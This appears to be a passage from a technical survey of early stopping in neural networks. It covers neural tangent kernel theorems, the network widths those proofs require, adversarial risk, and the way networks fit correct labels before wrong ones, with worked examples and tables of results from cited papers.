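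where the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss at $w^*$. Its eigenvalues $h_i$ measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. Gradient flow from zero then gives

$$w_i(t) = \left(1 - e^{-h_i t}\right) w_i^*.$$

Adding the penalty $\tfrac{p}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ moves the minimum to

$$w_i = \frac{h_i}{h_i + p}\, w_i^*,$$

as a deep-learning lecture from Princeton University also shows. These are the same two filters as before, with the curvatures $h_i$ in place of the eigenvalues $L_i$. When $h_i t$ is small, they agree at $p = 1/t$.

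The approximation is exact for a linear model with squared loss. For a network, it describes the penalised weights well if the penalty is weak, because those weights stay close to $w^*$. The weights reached by early stopping, however, depend on the whole path from the start of training, and most of that path may lie far from $w^*$.

The two-weight network from the introduction shows how large the error can be. Give it one example with input 1 and label 1, and keep both weights positive, so that the loss is $J = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$. One minimum is at $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, where the curvature along the line $w_1 = w_2$ is 2. If both weights start at 0.01, they stay equal throughout gradient flow:

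| Time | Actual value of each weight | Value from the quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

By time 1 the network has learned almost nothing, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight and both are tiny. The approximation predicts that it would have learned most of the rule by then. Near the start, the loss curves downwards along the path, with a curvature of about −1 instead of 2. If both weights started at exactly zero, the gradient would be zero and they would never move.

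The usual match between stopping time and penalty fails even in this tiny network. It pairs stopping at time 4 with a penalty of 0.25. That penalty gives weights of 0.87, close to the approximation of 0.89, but stopping at time 4 gives weights of 0.48, where the approximation gives 1.00.

The network also has infinitely many minima, since any two weights whose product is 1 fit the example. A penalty favours the smallest such weights, while the minimum that gradient descent approaches depends on where it starts. With cross-entropy, there may be no finite minimum around which to make the approximation. Wu and colleagues add that even in logistic regression the curvature changes during training, and the path need not pass near the weights that are best for new data.

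### Assumptions that a deep network violates

The comparison between stopping and a penalty depends on several assumptions that deep networks commonly violate:

- **Fixed directions and speeds.** Training changes a network's features and the curvature of its loss, so a slow direction can become fast. Even whether the signal lies mostly in fast directions can change.
- **A convex loss.** The bounds for general losses require convexity, but a network's loss can have many minima as well as regions that curve downwards.
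- **A start at zero.** Stopping keeps weights close to their starting point, while an ordinary penalty pulls them towards zero. People start networks from random weights, so the two methods may favour different solutions.
- **A finite minimum.** Ridge regression shrinks a finite solution. Cross-entropy can keep falling as the weights grow, so there may be no final weights to compare with.
- **Plain gradient descent with small steps.** Most of the theorems concern small steps that each use the whole training set. Small batches and large steps change the path, and Paik and colleagues show that other training algorithms can correspond to different penalties.

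## Very wide networks as linear models

A network can meet most of these assumptions almost exactly if it is wide enough, meaning that its hidden layers have enough units. A very wide network can fit its training data with tiny changes to its weights, and its output is almost linear in changes that small. In 2018, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler identified the linear model that such a network approaches. Other researchers have since used it to extend early-stopping theorems from kernel methods to networks.

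### The neural tangent kernel

Near the initial weights $\theta_0$, a network's output is approximately

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0),$$

where $\nabla f$ lists the slopes of the output with respect to each weight. The right-hand side is a linear model. Its features are the slopes at the start of training, and its trained weights are the movements $\theta - \theta_0$. The inner product of two inputs' features is the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

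$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

It measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output for the other.

A tangent kernel governs the training of every network, wide or not. On half the mean squared error, gradient flow moves the weights at the rate $-\frac1n\sum_j \nabla f(x_j)\,(f(x_j)-y_j)$. By the chain rule, the output for any input $x$ then changes at the rate

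$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n K_t(x,x_j)\,\bigl(f_t(x_j)-y_j\bigr).$$

This is exact, but $K_t$ usually changes as the weights move, so the equation has no simple solution. If the kernel stays fixed, it does. Let $r(t)$ be the list of residuals, the differences between the outputs and the labels, and let $K$ now stand for the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Then $dr/dt = -Kr/n$, and so

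$$r(t) = e^{-tK/n}\,r(0).$$

After training for time $t$, the residual along an eigenvector of $K/n$ with eigenvalue $L_i$ has shrunk by the factor $e^{-L_i t}$, so the network has fitted a fraction $1 - e^{-L_i t}$ of that component. Gradient flow in a linear model has the same spectral filter.

For some networks the kernel has a simple formula. Yang and Li (2024), in *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression*, use one hidden layer of units $\max(0, w\cdot x)$, add a constant 1 to each input, and train only the hidden layer. With very many units, the kernel is

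$$K(x,x') = (x\cdot x')\,\frac{\pi-\varphi}{2\pi},$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the inputs. The fraction is the share of randomly initialised units that are active, meaning above zero, for both inputs. For two inputs of equal length 60 degrees apart, a third of the units are active for both, and the kernel is a third of its value for identical inputs.

### Why a wide network's kernel barely changes

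The theorems usually divide the sum over the $m$ hidden units by $\sqrt m$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{k=1}^m a_k \max(0, w_k\cdot x).$$

The initial weights have a size of about 1. If the weights of each of the $m$ units move by $\delta$ in a helpful direction, the output changes by roughly $m\delta/\sqrt m = \sqrt m\,\delta$. To change the output by 1, each unit's weights therefore have to move by only about $1/\sqrt m$, which is 1% of their initial size with 10,000 units and 0.1% with a million.

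The kernel is an average over units. When only the hidden layer trains, a unit's contribution changes only if the unit switches between active and inactive for one of the inputs. Because the weights move so little, only units that start very close to the switching point can switch, and their share shrinks as the width grows. Training is called lazy when the weights barely move, so that the network behaves like a linear model.

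The two-weight network of the previous section was far from lazy. For an input of 1, its kernel is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which grew ten-thousandfold during training, from 0.0002 to 2, and this growth explains the plateau at the start. If the network instead has $m$ linear hidden units, initial weights of about 1, an initial output of zero and the factor $1/\sqrt m$, the kernel starts at about 2. Solving the equations of gradient flow shows that it ends at $\sqrt{4 + 4/m}$, which is 2.10 with 10 units, 2.01 with 100 and 2.0001 with 10,000. By time 1, the widest of these networks has learned 86% of the label, compared with less than 0.1% for the two-weight network.

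Whether training is lazy depends on the size of the initial weights and the scaling of the output as well as on the width. For example, if 100 units start with weights of 0.01, the kernel grows a thousandfold during training, from 0.0002 to 0.2.

Most of the theorems also use a mirrored initialisation, which pairs each unit with another that has the same incoming weights and the opposite outgoing weight. The outputs of each pair cancel, so the network's initial output is exactly zero, although its weights are not. The corresponding linear model therefore starts at zero, as the linear theory assumes.

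### A stopping theorem in one dimension

A proof that early stopping works for a wide network first shows that the network stays close to kernel regression, the linear model defined by the fixed kernel and trained on the same data. It then shows that kernel regression with early stopping is optimal. *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives such a proof for inputs that are single numbers.

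Earlier proofs showed that a wide network is close to kernel regression for one input at a time. This is too weak to bound the excess risk, which averages over all inputs, because the network could still differ greatly from kernel regression at some of them. Lai and colleagues proved that, for any tolerance, a sufficiently wide network stays within that tolerance of kernel regression at every input throughout training, with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows.

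For the second part, they showed that the $k$-th eigenvalue of the kernel shrinks like $1/k^2$. The kernel $\min(x,x')$ has the same property, and the best stopping time for that kernel grows like $n^{2/3}$. The theorem for networks has these conditions:

- The network has one hidden layer of $\max(0,\cdot)$ units, and gradient flow trains all its weights from a mirrored start.
- The inputs are independent draws from an interval, and the labels have independent normal noise.
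- The true function belongs to the class that the kernel defines, with a bound on its size in that class.
- The width and the number of examples are sufficiently large.

If training stops at a time proportional to $n^{2/3}$, the excess risk is at most a constant times the minimax rate, $n^{-2/3}$, apart from a factor that depends on the required confidence.

Lai and colleagues also analysed training without early stopping when the inputs are equally spaced. After a time of order $n^2\ln n$, the network's output almost coincides with straight lines joining neighbouring training points. Because these lines pass through the noisy labels, the noise contributes an error with variance $\left((1-u)^2+u^2\right)s^2$ at a fraction $u$ of the way between two points, where $s^2$ is the variance of the label noise. Averaged over the gap, this is $\tfrac23 s^2$, however many examples there are. As the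 number of examples grows, the excess risk of the stopped network goes to zero, but that of the fully trained network stays at about two thirds of the noise variance.

The smallest eigenvalue of $K/n$ is of order $1/n^2$, so the network takes a time of order $n^2$ to learn the slowest direction. Ignoring constants, training on 1,000 examples should stop at a time of about 100, whereas fitting all the noise takes a time of about 7 million.

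In the linear model of Advani and colleagues, overtraining did little harm when weights far outnumbered examples, but here it does lasting harm however wide the network is. In one dimension, a new input almost always lies between two training inputs, so a network that follows straight lines between noisy labels carries that noise into its predictions. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much harm overtraining does, even among linear models. Many fully trained image classifiers nevertheless do well. Lai and colleagues attribute this partly to training runs that end before the loss is close to zero.

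### Deeper networks, noise-free data and classification

A residual network, such as ResNet-50, is made of blocks that each add a correction to their input. *Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks* (Lai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) extended the argument to these networks, for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Stopping at a time proportional to $n^{d/(2d-1)}$ gives an excess risk proportional to $n^{-d/(2d-1)}$, which is again the minimax rate. The result for full training is weaker than the one-dimensional theorem, because it shows only that the excess risk shrinks more slowly than any power of $n$ and does not rule out that it eventually reaches zero.

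Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2021), in *Nonparametric Regression with Shallow Overparameterized Neural Networks Trained by GD*, isolated the effect of label noise in networks with one hidden layer of smooth units, training only that layer. Without noise, the error shrinks like $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, the minimax rate for functions with a bounded slope, even if training continues forever. The argument needs no kernel, only that a new input usually lies close to a training input, where the network's output is correct, and that neither the network nor the true function can change much over a short distance.

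That argument fails with noise because the network fits wrong values at the training inputs. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári therefore assumed that the true function also belongs to the kernel's class and is somewhat smoother than the class requires. They stopped training after $n^{1/(2(r+1))}$ steps, where $r > \tfrac12$ measures the extra smoothness. This is at most $n^{1/3}$, or 10 steps for 1,000 examples. The excess risk then shrinks like $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, plus a term that depends on $r$.

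Kuzborskij and Szepesvári bound the total error on new labels, which can never be lower than the noise variance, so Yang and Li are wrong to list the result as suboptimal because the bound contains that variance. The slow rate is a better objection. In ten dimensions, halving an error that shrinks like $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ takes 64 times as much data, while stopped kernel regression can halve its error with about four times as much if the true function belongs to the kernel's class.

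In 2021, Ji, Li and Telgarsky proved that early stopping works for classification networks with one hidden layer, trained with two-class cross-entropy. With enough data, width and training steps, the loss and classification error come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, and the predicted probabilities to the true ones. The result covers noisy labels and resembles the later one by Wu and colleagues for logistic regression. Ji, Li and Telgarsky did not prove that stopping is necessary.

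### Inputs from any distribution

Real inputs are rarely uniform on a sphere, and Yang and Li proved a stopping theorem that requires the inputs only to be bounded and have a probability density. They train the hidden layer of a network with $\max(0,\cdot)$ units by gradient descent with a fixed step size, and assume that the true function belongs to the kernel's class. The excess risk is then of the same order as the best known bound for stopped kernel regression with the same kernel. The theorem gives a latest stopping time, and stopping at any point between a fixed fraction of that time and the time itself gives the same rate.

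For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, the $k$-th eigenvalue of this kernel shrinks like $k^{-(d+1)/d}$. The stopping time then grows like $n^{(d+1)/(2d+1)}$, and the excess risk shrinks like $n^{-(d+1)/(2d+1)}$. When $d = 10$, the stopping time's exponent is $11/21$, or about 0.52, so quadrupling the data roughly doubles the stopping time and halves the excess risk.

*On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, by El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026), covers true functions that are rougher or smoother than those in the kernel's class. It mainly studies problems in which one regression is nested inside another, but it includes a stopping theorem for a single network with one hidden layer. If the true function has $\beta$ derivatives (not necessarily a whole number), the stopping time grows like $n^{(d+1)/(2\beta+d)}$ and the excess risk shrinks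 like $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors in the risk. Functions in the kernel's class have $(d+1)/2$ derivatives. The next table evaluates these formulas for 1,000 examples in ten dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Derivatives of the true function | Stopping time | Excess risk | Data needed to halve the excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 228 | 0.14 | 11 times as much |
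| 5.5 (the kernel's class) | 37 | 0.027 | 3.8 times as much |
| 11 | 11 | 0.009 | 2.7 times as much |

The best stopping time is about 20 times later for the roughest function than for the smoothest, with the same network and amount of data. A rougher function has more of its signal in directions that the network learns slowly, so training has to continue for longer.

### When someone can alter the inputs

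A network can have a low average error and still do very badly in narrow regions. In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) studied the adversarial risk, which is the average squared error when an attacker can move each new input up to a distance $q$ in the worst direction. For networks with at least two hidden layers and any true function with $\beta > d/2$ derivatives, they proved that stopping at time $n^{(d+1)/(2\beta+d)}$ gives the minimax rate for this risk too. This time is the same as for the ordinary excess risk and does not depend on $q$.

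Long training makes the adversarial risk grow with the amount of data. An attacker can reach roughly $nq^d$ training inputs from a new input. A network that fits every label also fits the noise in those labels, so the attacker can choose the input with the largest error. Among $k$ normally distributed errors with variance $s^2$, the largest squared error is roughly $2s^2\ln k$, which is about $4.6s^2$ for 10 reachable inputs and $13.8s^2$ for 1,000. Hou and colleagues proved that the risk grows at least in proportion to $\ln(nq^d)$ once the training time exceeds $n^{1+6/d}$, as long as the number of reachable inputs keeps growing. For 1,000 examples in ten dimensions, that threshold is about 63,000, ignoring constants.

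They also examined a kernel with an added narrow spike around each training input. A model with this kernel can fit all the noise inside the spikes and still have an average error that tends to zero, but its adversarial risk grows without limit. Overtraining can therefore do harm even when ordinary test error stays flat.

Hou and colleagues computed the exact training curves of kernel regression for two artificial datasets and a dataset on diabetes progression. All the curves were U-shaped, including those with no attacker. They found the same shape when they trained a real network with 100,000 hidden units on ten examples. These are small regression problems, most of them with artificial noise, for which linear theory would predict a U-shape.

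### How wide the networks must be

The closeness part of these proofs requires enormous widths. Yang and Li's theorem requires a number of hidden units of at least the order of

$$m \approx n^{25a/(2a+1)}\,d^{5/2}$$

when the $k$-th eigenvalue of the kernel shrinks like $k^{-2a}$. For uniform inputs on a sphere, $2a = (d+1)/d$. With $d = 10$ this gives $a = 0.55$, and the exponent of $n$ is $13.75/2.1 \approx 6.55$. With 1,000 examples, the two factors are

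$$1{,}000^{6.55} \approx 4.4\times10^{19} \quad\text{and}\quad 10^{5/2} \approx 316,$$

so the network needs about $1.4\times10^{22}$ hidden units, ignoring constants. Each unit has 11 trained weights. Storing them at four bytes each would take about 600 billion terabytes. Doubling the number of examples multiplies the required width by about 94.

This is a large improvement on some earlier theorems, two of which, according to Yang and Li, require a width of at least order $n^{24}$. The table omits constants and logarithms, and its last column also omits the dependence on the dimension and the initial weights.

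| Training examples | Earlier theorems | Yang and Li, ten dimensions | Kuzborskij and Szepesvári |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10^{24}$ | $10^{9}$ | $10^{4}$ |
| 100 | $10^{48}$ | $4\times10^{15}$ | $10^{8}$ |
| 1,000 | $10^{72}$ | $1.4\times10^{22}$ | $10^{12}$ |

Kuzborskij and Szepesvári require the fewest hidden units, about $n^4$, probably because smooth units do not switch abruptly and their theorem guarantees only a slower rate. This is still a trillion hidden units for 1,000 examples.

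These widths are sufficient for the proofs, but much narrower networks may behave in the same way. Each proof adds up worst cases over all the inputs and the whole training run, so the resulting bound is likely to be far too pessimistic. For residual networks, the bound on the difference between the network's kernel and the fixed kernel is about $m^{-1/12}$, so halving it takes about 4,000 times the width. In the example with linear units, the actual change in the kernel shrank like $1/m$. The theorems cannot settle how far a network of practical size departs from its initial kernel, so this has to be measured.

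### Which stopping times one can calculate

A theorem that recommends stopping at a time proportional to $n^{2/3}$ does not give a number, because the constant depends on the noise and the true function. Most of the other stopping times also depend on something that people do not know:

| Theorem | Stopping time | What one would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, one dimension | Proportional to $n^{2/3}$ | The constant |
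| Lai and colleagues, residual networks | Proportional to $n^{d/(2d-1)}$ | The constant |
| Kuzborskij and Szepesvári | $n^{1/(2(r+1))}$ steps | The smoothness $r$ |
| Hou and colleagues, El Khoury and colleagues | $n^{(d+1)/(2\beta+d)}$ | The number of derivatives $\beta$ |
| Yang and Li | Calculated from the kernel's eigenvalues | The noise variance |

Yang and Li's rule is the most practical of these. It is the same as Raskutti and colleagues' rule for kernels, except that the limit on the estimated variance is $1/t$ instead of $1/(4e^2t)$, so training continues for longer. Because the formula for the kernel is known, one can calculate the stopping time before training the network.

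Kuzborskij and Szepesvári suggest using a validation set when the smoothness is unknown. They expect this to increase their bound by only a constant factor, but did not analyse it. If the network behaves like kernel regression, the results on validation for linear models should apply to it too.

Martin Xavier, Chamoin and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step Early Stopping Strategy using Neural Tangent Kernel Theory and Rademacher Complexity*, avoided the need for great width by training for a single step. One step depends only on the kernel at the start, so it doesn't matter whether the kernel would change later. Like Hoang and colleagues, they used an upper limit on the error on new data that includes a term for the size of the weights, and they chose the step size that gives the lowest limit. The stopping time is

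$$t_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{\lambda_1},$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix (without the division by $n$). The number $\gamma$ depends on the network's initial errors and on an estimate of its largest possible error. It rises when the growth of the weights adds more to the limit.

They tested the rule on a network with ten hidden units, trained on 800 examples to imitate the controller of an oscillator. With $\gamma = 0.18$ and $\lambda_1 = 34.6$, the rule stopped training at $t = 0.024$. The test loss had fallen from 0.39 to 0.10 by then, but it reached its minimum of 0.054 at $t = 0.08$. The rule therefore stopped in less than a third of the best training time, when the test loss was almost twice its minimum. When they tried to apply the rule to a second step, the calculation no longer guaranteed an improvement.

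This network was trained on far more examples than it had weights, the opposite of the case the width theorems cover. Martin Xavier and colleagues also argue informally that in very wide networks the error on new data falls almost to zero, so there is no overfitting. That cannot be true when the labels are noisy, because no model can predict the noise in new labels.

### What the linear result leaves out

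These theorems apply the linear theory to networks wide enough to train almost like linear models. They are strong evidence that nonlinearity in the weights does not by itself prevent early stopping from working, since a nonlinear network can still follow the linear model's path closely. They give no support for using the linear theory to explain early stopping in a network whose kernel changes substantially during training.

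Depth makes almost no difference under lazy training, which is one sign that the linear model leaves something out. Hou and colleagues show that, for fully connected networks with $\max(0,\cdot)$ units, the kernel defines the same class of functions however many hidden layers there are. The best rate and the growth of the stopping time with $n$ are therefore the same for shallow and deep networks. If lazy training fully explained how these networks learn, people would have little reason to use deep ones.

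The smoothness assumption also becomes very strong for high-dimensional inputs. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a function in the kernel's class would need more than 1,500 derivatives. For functions that are only known to have a bounded slope, the guaranteed error shrinks like $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, and halving it would take $2^{1537}$ times as much data. Learning from real images is much easier than this rate implies, because they vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. But theorems of this kind cannot explain how well image networks perform when trained on 50,000 examples.

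El Khoury and colleagues compared lazy training with feature learning, in which the network's internal representation of the inputs changes substantially. In lazy training on 100 to 25,600 artificial examples, their method improved with more data at about the rate their theory predicts. They also divided the networks' outputs by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$, which makes feature learning possible, and varied the size of the initial weights. Both nested regressions had their lowest test losses when the initial weights were small and the networks learned features. The losses rose as larger initial weights made training lazier. A stopping time can thus be optimal for the linear model that a network approaches, even though the same kind of network would do better if it learned features.

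## Why correct labels are fitted before wrong ones

Many researchers have reported that a classifier trained on data with some wrong labels first learns what the examples of a class have in common, and only later memorises the wrong labels. If so, at some point early in training the network has learned most of the true rule and few of the wrong labels. One explanation is based on how the inputs cluster, and it applies to far narrower networks than the theorems on lazy training do.

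### Evidence for two phases

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) gave the first systematic evidence that networks fit correct labels before wrong ones. Others had recently shown that networks can fit completely random labels. Arpit and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 4,096 units on MNIST and small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with 20% to 80% of the labels replaced by random ones. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels.

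"A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks" reports how often a network misclassified each of 1,000 examples after a single epoch of training, across 100 different starting points. With real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, which suggests that it was learning patterns that suit some examples better than others. When the inputs were pure noise, the misclassification rate varied between examples no more than it would by chance.

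Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured the two phases in more detail in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units on all 60,000 MNIST training images for 200 epochs. They spread the wrong labels evenly over the nine incorrect digits. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Wrong labels | Mislabelled images given their true class at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch by which half the wrong labels were memorised | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
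|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 18 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 20 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 21 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 83% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 23 | 20.0% |

Even with 80% wrong labels, the true class is the most common label for each digit, at 20% against about 9% for each of the others. Test accuracy peaked earlier when more labels were wrong, as linear theory predicts. By epoch 200, it was close to the share of correct labels, roughly what copying the label of a single similar training image would give. With no wrong labels, long training barely reduced test accuracy, from a peak of 98.6% to 98.5% at the end.

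Early in training, a network learns patterns that the examples share, and these may be false. When Baygorrea and Gomes gave every image a wrong label, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had learned which label each kind of image never had. In another test, they changed 40% of the labels of each digit to the next digit up. After one epoch, the network predicted the wrong label for 21% of the mislabelled images, close to the 19% expected if its predictions had not depended on which images were mislabelled, so it had learned the mistake as a pattern. Early stopping therefore protects less well against mistakes that labellers make consistently.

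### Why clustered inputs produce this order

In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019), Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak explained why networks fit correct labels first, assuming that inputs form tight clusters, each belonging to one class. Their argument uses the network's Jacobian, a matrix in which each row lists the slopes of the output with respect to every weight for one training example. The inner product of two rows is the neural tangent kernel for those two examples. The squared singular values of the Jacobian are therefore the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, which set how fast the network fits the labels along each eigenvector.

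Inputs in the same cluster have nearly identical rows, so almost any change to the weights moves their outputs together. This gives the Jacobian one large singular value for each cluster and many small ones for the differences within clusters. The error that the network has to remove splits in two:

$$\underbrace{y - f}_{\text{error on the given labels}} = \underbrace{\tilde y - f}_{\text{error on the true labels}} + \underbrace{y - \tilde y}_{\text{wrong labels}},$$

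where $f$ lists the network's outputs, $y$ the given labels and $\tilde y$ the true ones. The true labels are the same throughout a cluster, so the first part lies along the large singular values. Wrong labels make an example differ from its neighbours, so the second part lies mostly along the small ones.

Take one cluster of ten examples whose true label is 1, two of them mislabelled as −1. Let the kernel be 1 between an input and itself and 0.99 between any two different inputs. The kernel matrix then has one eigenvalue of 9.91, for moving all ten outputs together, and nine of 0.01, for moving them apart. If the outputs start at zero and the kernel stays fixed, gradient flow gives:

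| Time | Output for the eight correct examples | Output for the two mislabelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 500 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | −0.99 |

By time 5 the network has learned the average label, 0.6, and puts all ten examples in the right class. It takes about a hundred times as long to put the mislabelled examples in the wrong class. Stopping early does not remove all the effects of the noise, because the wrong labels have pulled the average down from 1 to 0.6. If more than half the labels in the cluster were wrong, the network would learn the wrong class first.

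### The theorem and its conditions

Li and colleagues proved that this happens in a network with one hidden layer of smooth units, trained by gradient descent on squared loss with its output weights fixed. The main conditions are:

- **Clusters.** The inputs have length 1 and form $K$ clusters of roughly equal size. Each input lies within a distance $\varepsilon_0$ of its cluster's centre, and centres from different classes are at least $2\varepsilon_0$ apart.
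- **Tightness.** The radius $\varepsilon_0$ is at most a constant times $\delta\lambda^2/K^2$. Here $\lambda$ measures how well the network can tell the centres apart, and $\delta$ is the smallest gap between the numbers that stand for different classes, all of which lie between −1 and 1.
- **Noise.** At most a fraction $\delta/8$ of the labels in any cluster are wrong.
- **Width.** The number of hidden units is at least a constant times $K^2\lVert C\rVert^4/\lambda^4$, where $\lVert C\rVert$ is the largest singular value of the matrix of cluster centres.

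With high probability, after a number of steps proportional to $\lVert C\rVert^2/\lambda$, the network's output is closest to the correct class for every input within $\varepsilon_0$ of a cluster centre, including the mislabelled training examples.

The required width does not depend on the number of examples, unlike in the theorems on lazy training. For ten well-separated clusters, it is between about 100 and 10,000 units, ignoring constants. The other conditions are stricter. With two classes labelled −1 and 1, up to 25% of the labels can be wrong. With ten classes whose labels are equally spaced, the limit is only 2.8%, far below the noise that the MNIST network tolerated. For ten clusters in two classes, each cluster would need a radius of at most about 0.02, ignoring constants, but real images of the same kind differ by much more.

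In a second theorem, Li and colleagues proved a lower bound on how far the weights have to move to fit a wrong label. Suppose that two inputs at most $\varepsilon_0$ apart have labels that differ by at least $\delta$. To fit both, the network has to change its output by $\delta$ over a distance of $\varepsilon_0$, which requires moving the weights by at least about $\delta/\varepsilon_0$. A single wrong label is enough to require this movement. Learning the clusters only requires a movement of order $\sqrt{K}$. For ten clusters as tight as the first theorem requires, the weights have to move about 100 to fit a wrong label and about 3 to learn the clusters, ignoring constants and $\lambda$.

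### How well real networks fit the argument

To check the assumption about the Jacobian, Li and colleagues computed it for ResNet-20, a small residual network, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. Only 10 to 20 singular values were larger than a tenth of the largest. Learning speed is proportional to the square of the singular value, so the network would learn all the other directions at less than a hundredth of the top speed. The spread of singular values was similar before and after training.

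They also trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on 400 artificial examples in two clusters, with about 15% of the labels wrong. It classified well after a few steps. At step 80 the losses on correct and wrong labels were clearly separate, but by step 4,500 the network had fitted the wrong labels too and the losses overlapped. The clusters had a radius of 0.5 and the share of wrong labels was slightly higher than the theorem allows, so the effect also occurs outside the conditions under which it was proved.

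The mechanism is the spectral filter of linear theory, applied to groups of similar examples. The clustering argument adds a reason why the signal should lie in the directions that are fitted fastest, which is that similar examples usually have the same true label. But in the proof, the weights stay close to their starting point, so it does not cover networks whose features change substantially. Similar singular values before and after training do not show that the features stayed the same, because the corresponding directions may have changed.

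### Cross-entropy and the growing pull of wrong labels

With cross-entropy, wrong labels also gain influence during training because each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the difference between the predicted probability and the label. Suppose 80 of 100 similar examples are labelled correctly and 20 wrongly. When the network starts by giving each of two classes a probability of 50%, the total pull is $80 \times 0.5 = 40$ towards the true class and $20 \times 0.5 = 10$ away from it. Once the network gives the true class 80%, the two totals are equal, at $80 \times 0.2 = 16$ and $20 \times 0.8 = 16$. The pulls through features that all the examples share then cancel, and further training can lower the loss only if the network learns to distinguish the mislabelled examples from the rest.

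*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proved that even a linear classifier goes through both phases. The inputs in the proof come from two well-separated clouds, with slightly fewer dimensions than examples. The classifier first gets better at predicting the true labels of the mislabelled examples, then eventually memorises every wrong label. Seeing the two phases in a network is therefore not evidence that it is learning features.

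### Methods that use the early phase

**Continuing to train without memorising.** Liu and colleagues used the early phase to protect the rest of training. Their method, early-learning regularisation, keeps a running average $t_i$ of the network's past predictions for each example and adds a term to the cross-entropy:

$$\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1 - p_i\cdot t_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the current prediction and $\beta$ sets the strength. The term is lowest when the network keeps to its earlier predictions. For a mislabelled example, it counteracts the pull of the wrong label. For a correct one, it keeps up a pull that would otherwise fade.

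Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained ResNet-18 on noisy CIFAR-10 labels for different numbers of epochs, then froze the earlier layers and retrained the rest on clean labels. They found that wrong labels harmed the later layers sooner and more severely than the earlier ones. Their method therefore stops training different layers at different times. It trains the whole network for 25 epochs, then reinitialises the later layers and retrains them for 7 epochs, and then does the same with the last layer for 5, each time keeping the preceding layers fixed. A single stopping time can also be a poor compromise in linear theory.

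Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, counted how many training examples changed their predicted class from one epoch to the next. This number falls while the network learns shared patterns and rises when it starts fitting wrong labels, which also changes its predictions for correctly labelled examples. Their rule, Label Wave, smooths the count over several epochs and stops training at the first minimum.

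| Method | Data and noise | Accuracy without the method | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-learning regularisation (Liu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 40% | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| Same | CIFAR-10, 80% | 53.8% | 73.9% |
| Same | CIFAR-100, 40% | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| Same | Clothing photographs, about 38% real mistakes | 69.1% | 72.9% |
| Layers stopped separately (Bai and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 50% | 70.8% | 75.9% |
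| Label Wave (Yuan and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 40% | 80.3% | 81.6% |
| Same | CIFAR-100, 40% | 49.7% | 51.0% |

Bai and colleagues compared their method with the same network stopped at epoch 25, which may not be its best epoch. Their experiments also included a more demanding comparison, in which ordinary training with 10% of the images held out for validation reached 75.5% accuracy at the same noise level, almost as high as stopping the layers separately. They gained more by using the resulting network to pick out examples that were probably labelled correctly and then training further on those, which raised accuracy to 87.5%.

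Yuan and colleagues compared Label Wave with holding out 5% of the images for validation, the best of four validation sizes. Label Wave's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 0.15 points below that of the best epoch, so a better stopping rule could add at most 0.15 points. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, together with random changes to the images raised its accuracy from 66.8% to 81.6%, a far larger gain than the choice of stopping rule gave. Yuan and colleagues say the rule does not apply when there is little or no label noise, and stopping early may then be unnecessary.

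Baygorrea and Gomes tested Label Wave again in 2026, alongside validation with noisy labels and a new rule based on the shape of the predicted probabilities. The new rule did about as well as the established ones with up to 40% wrong labels, but much worse with 60% or more.

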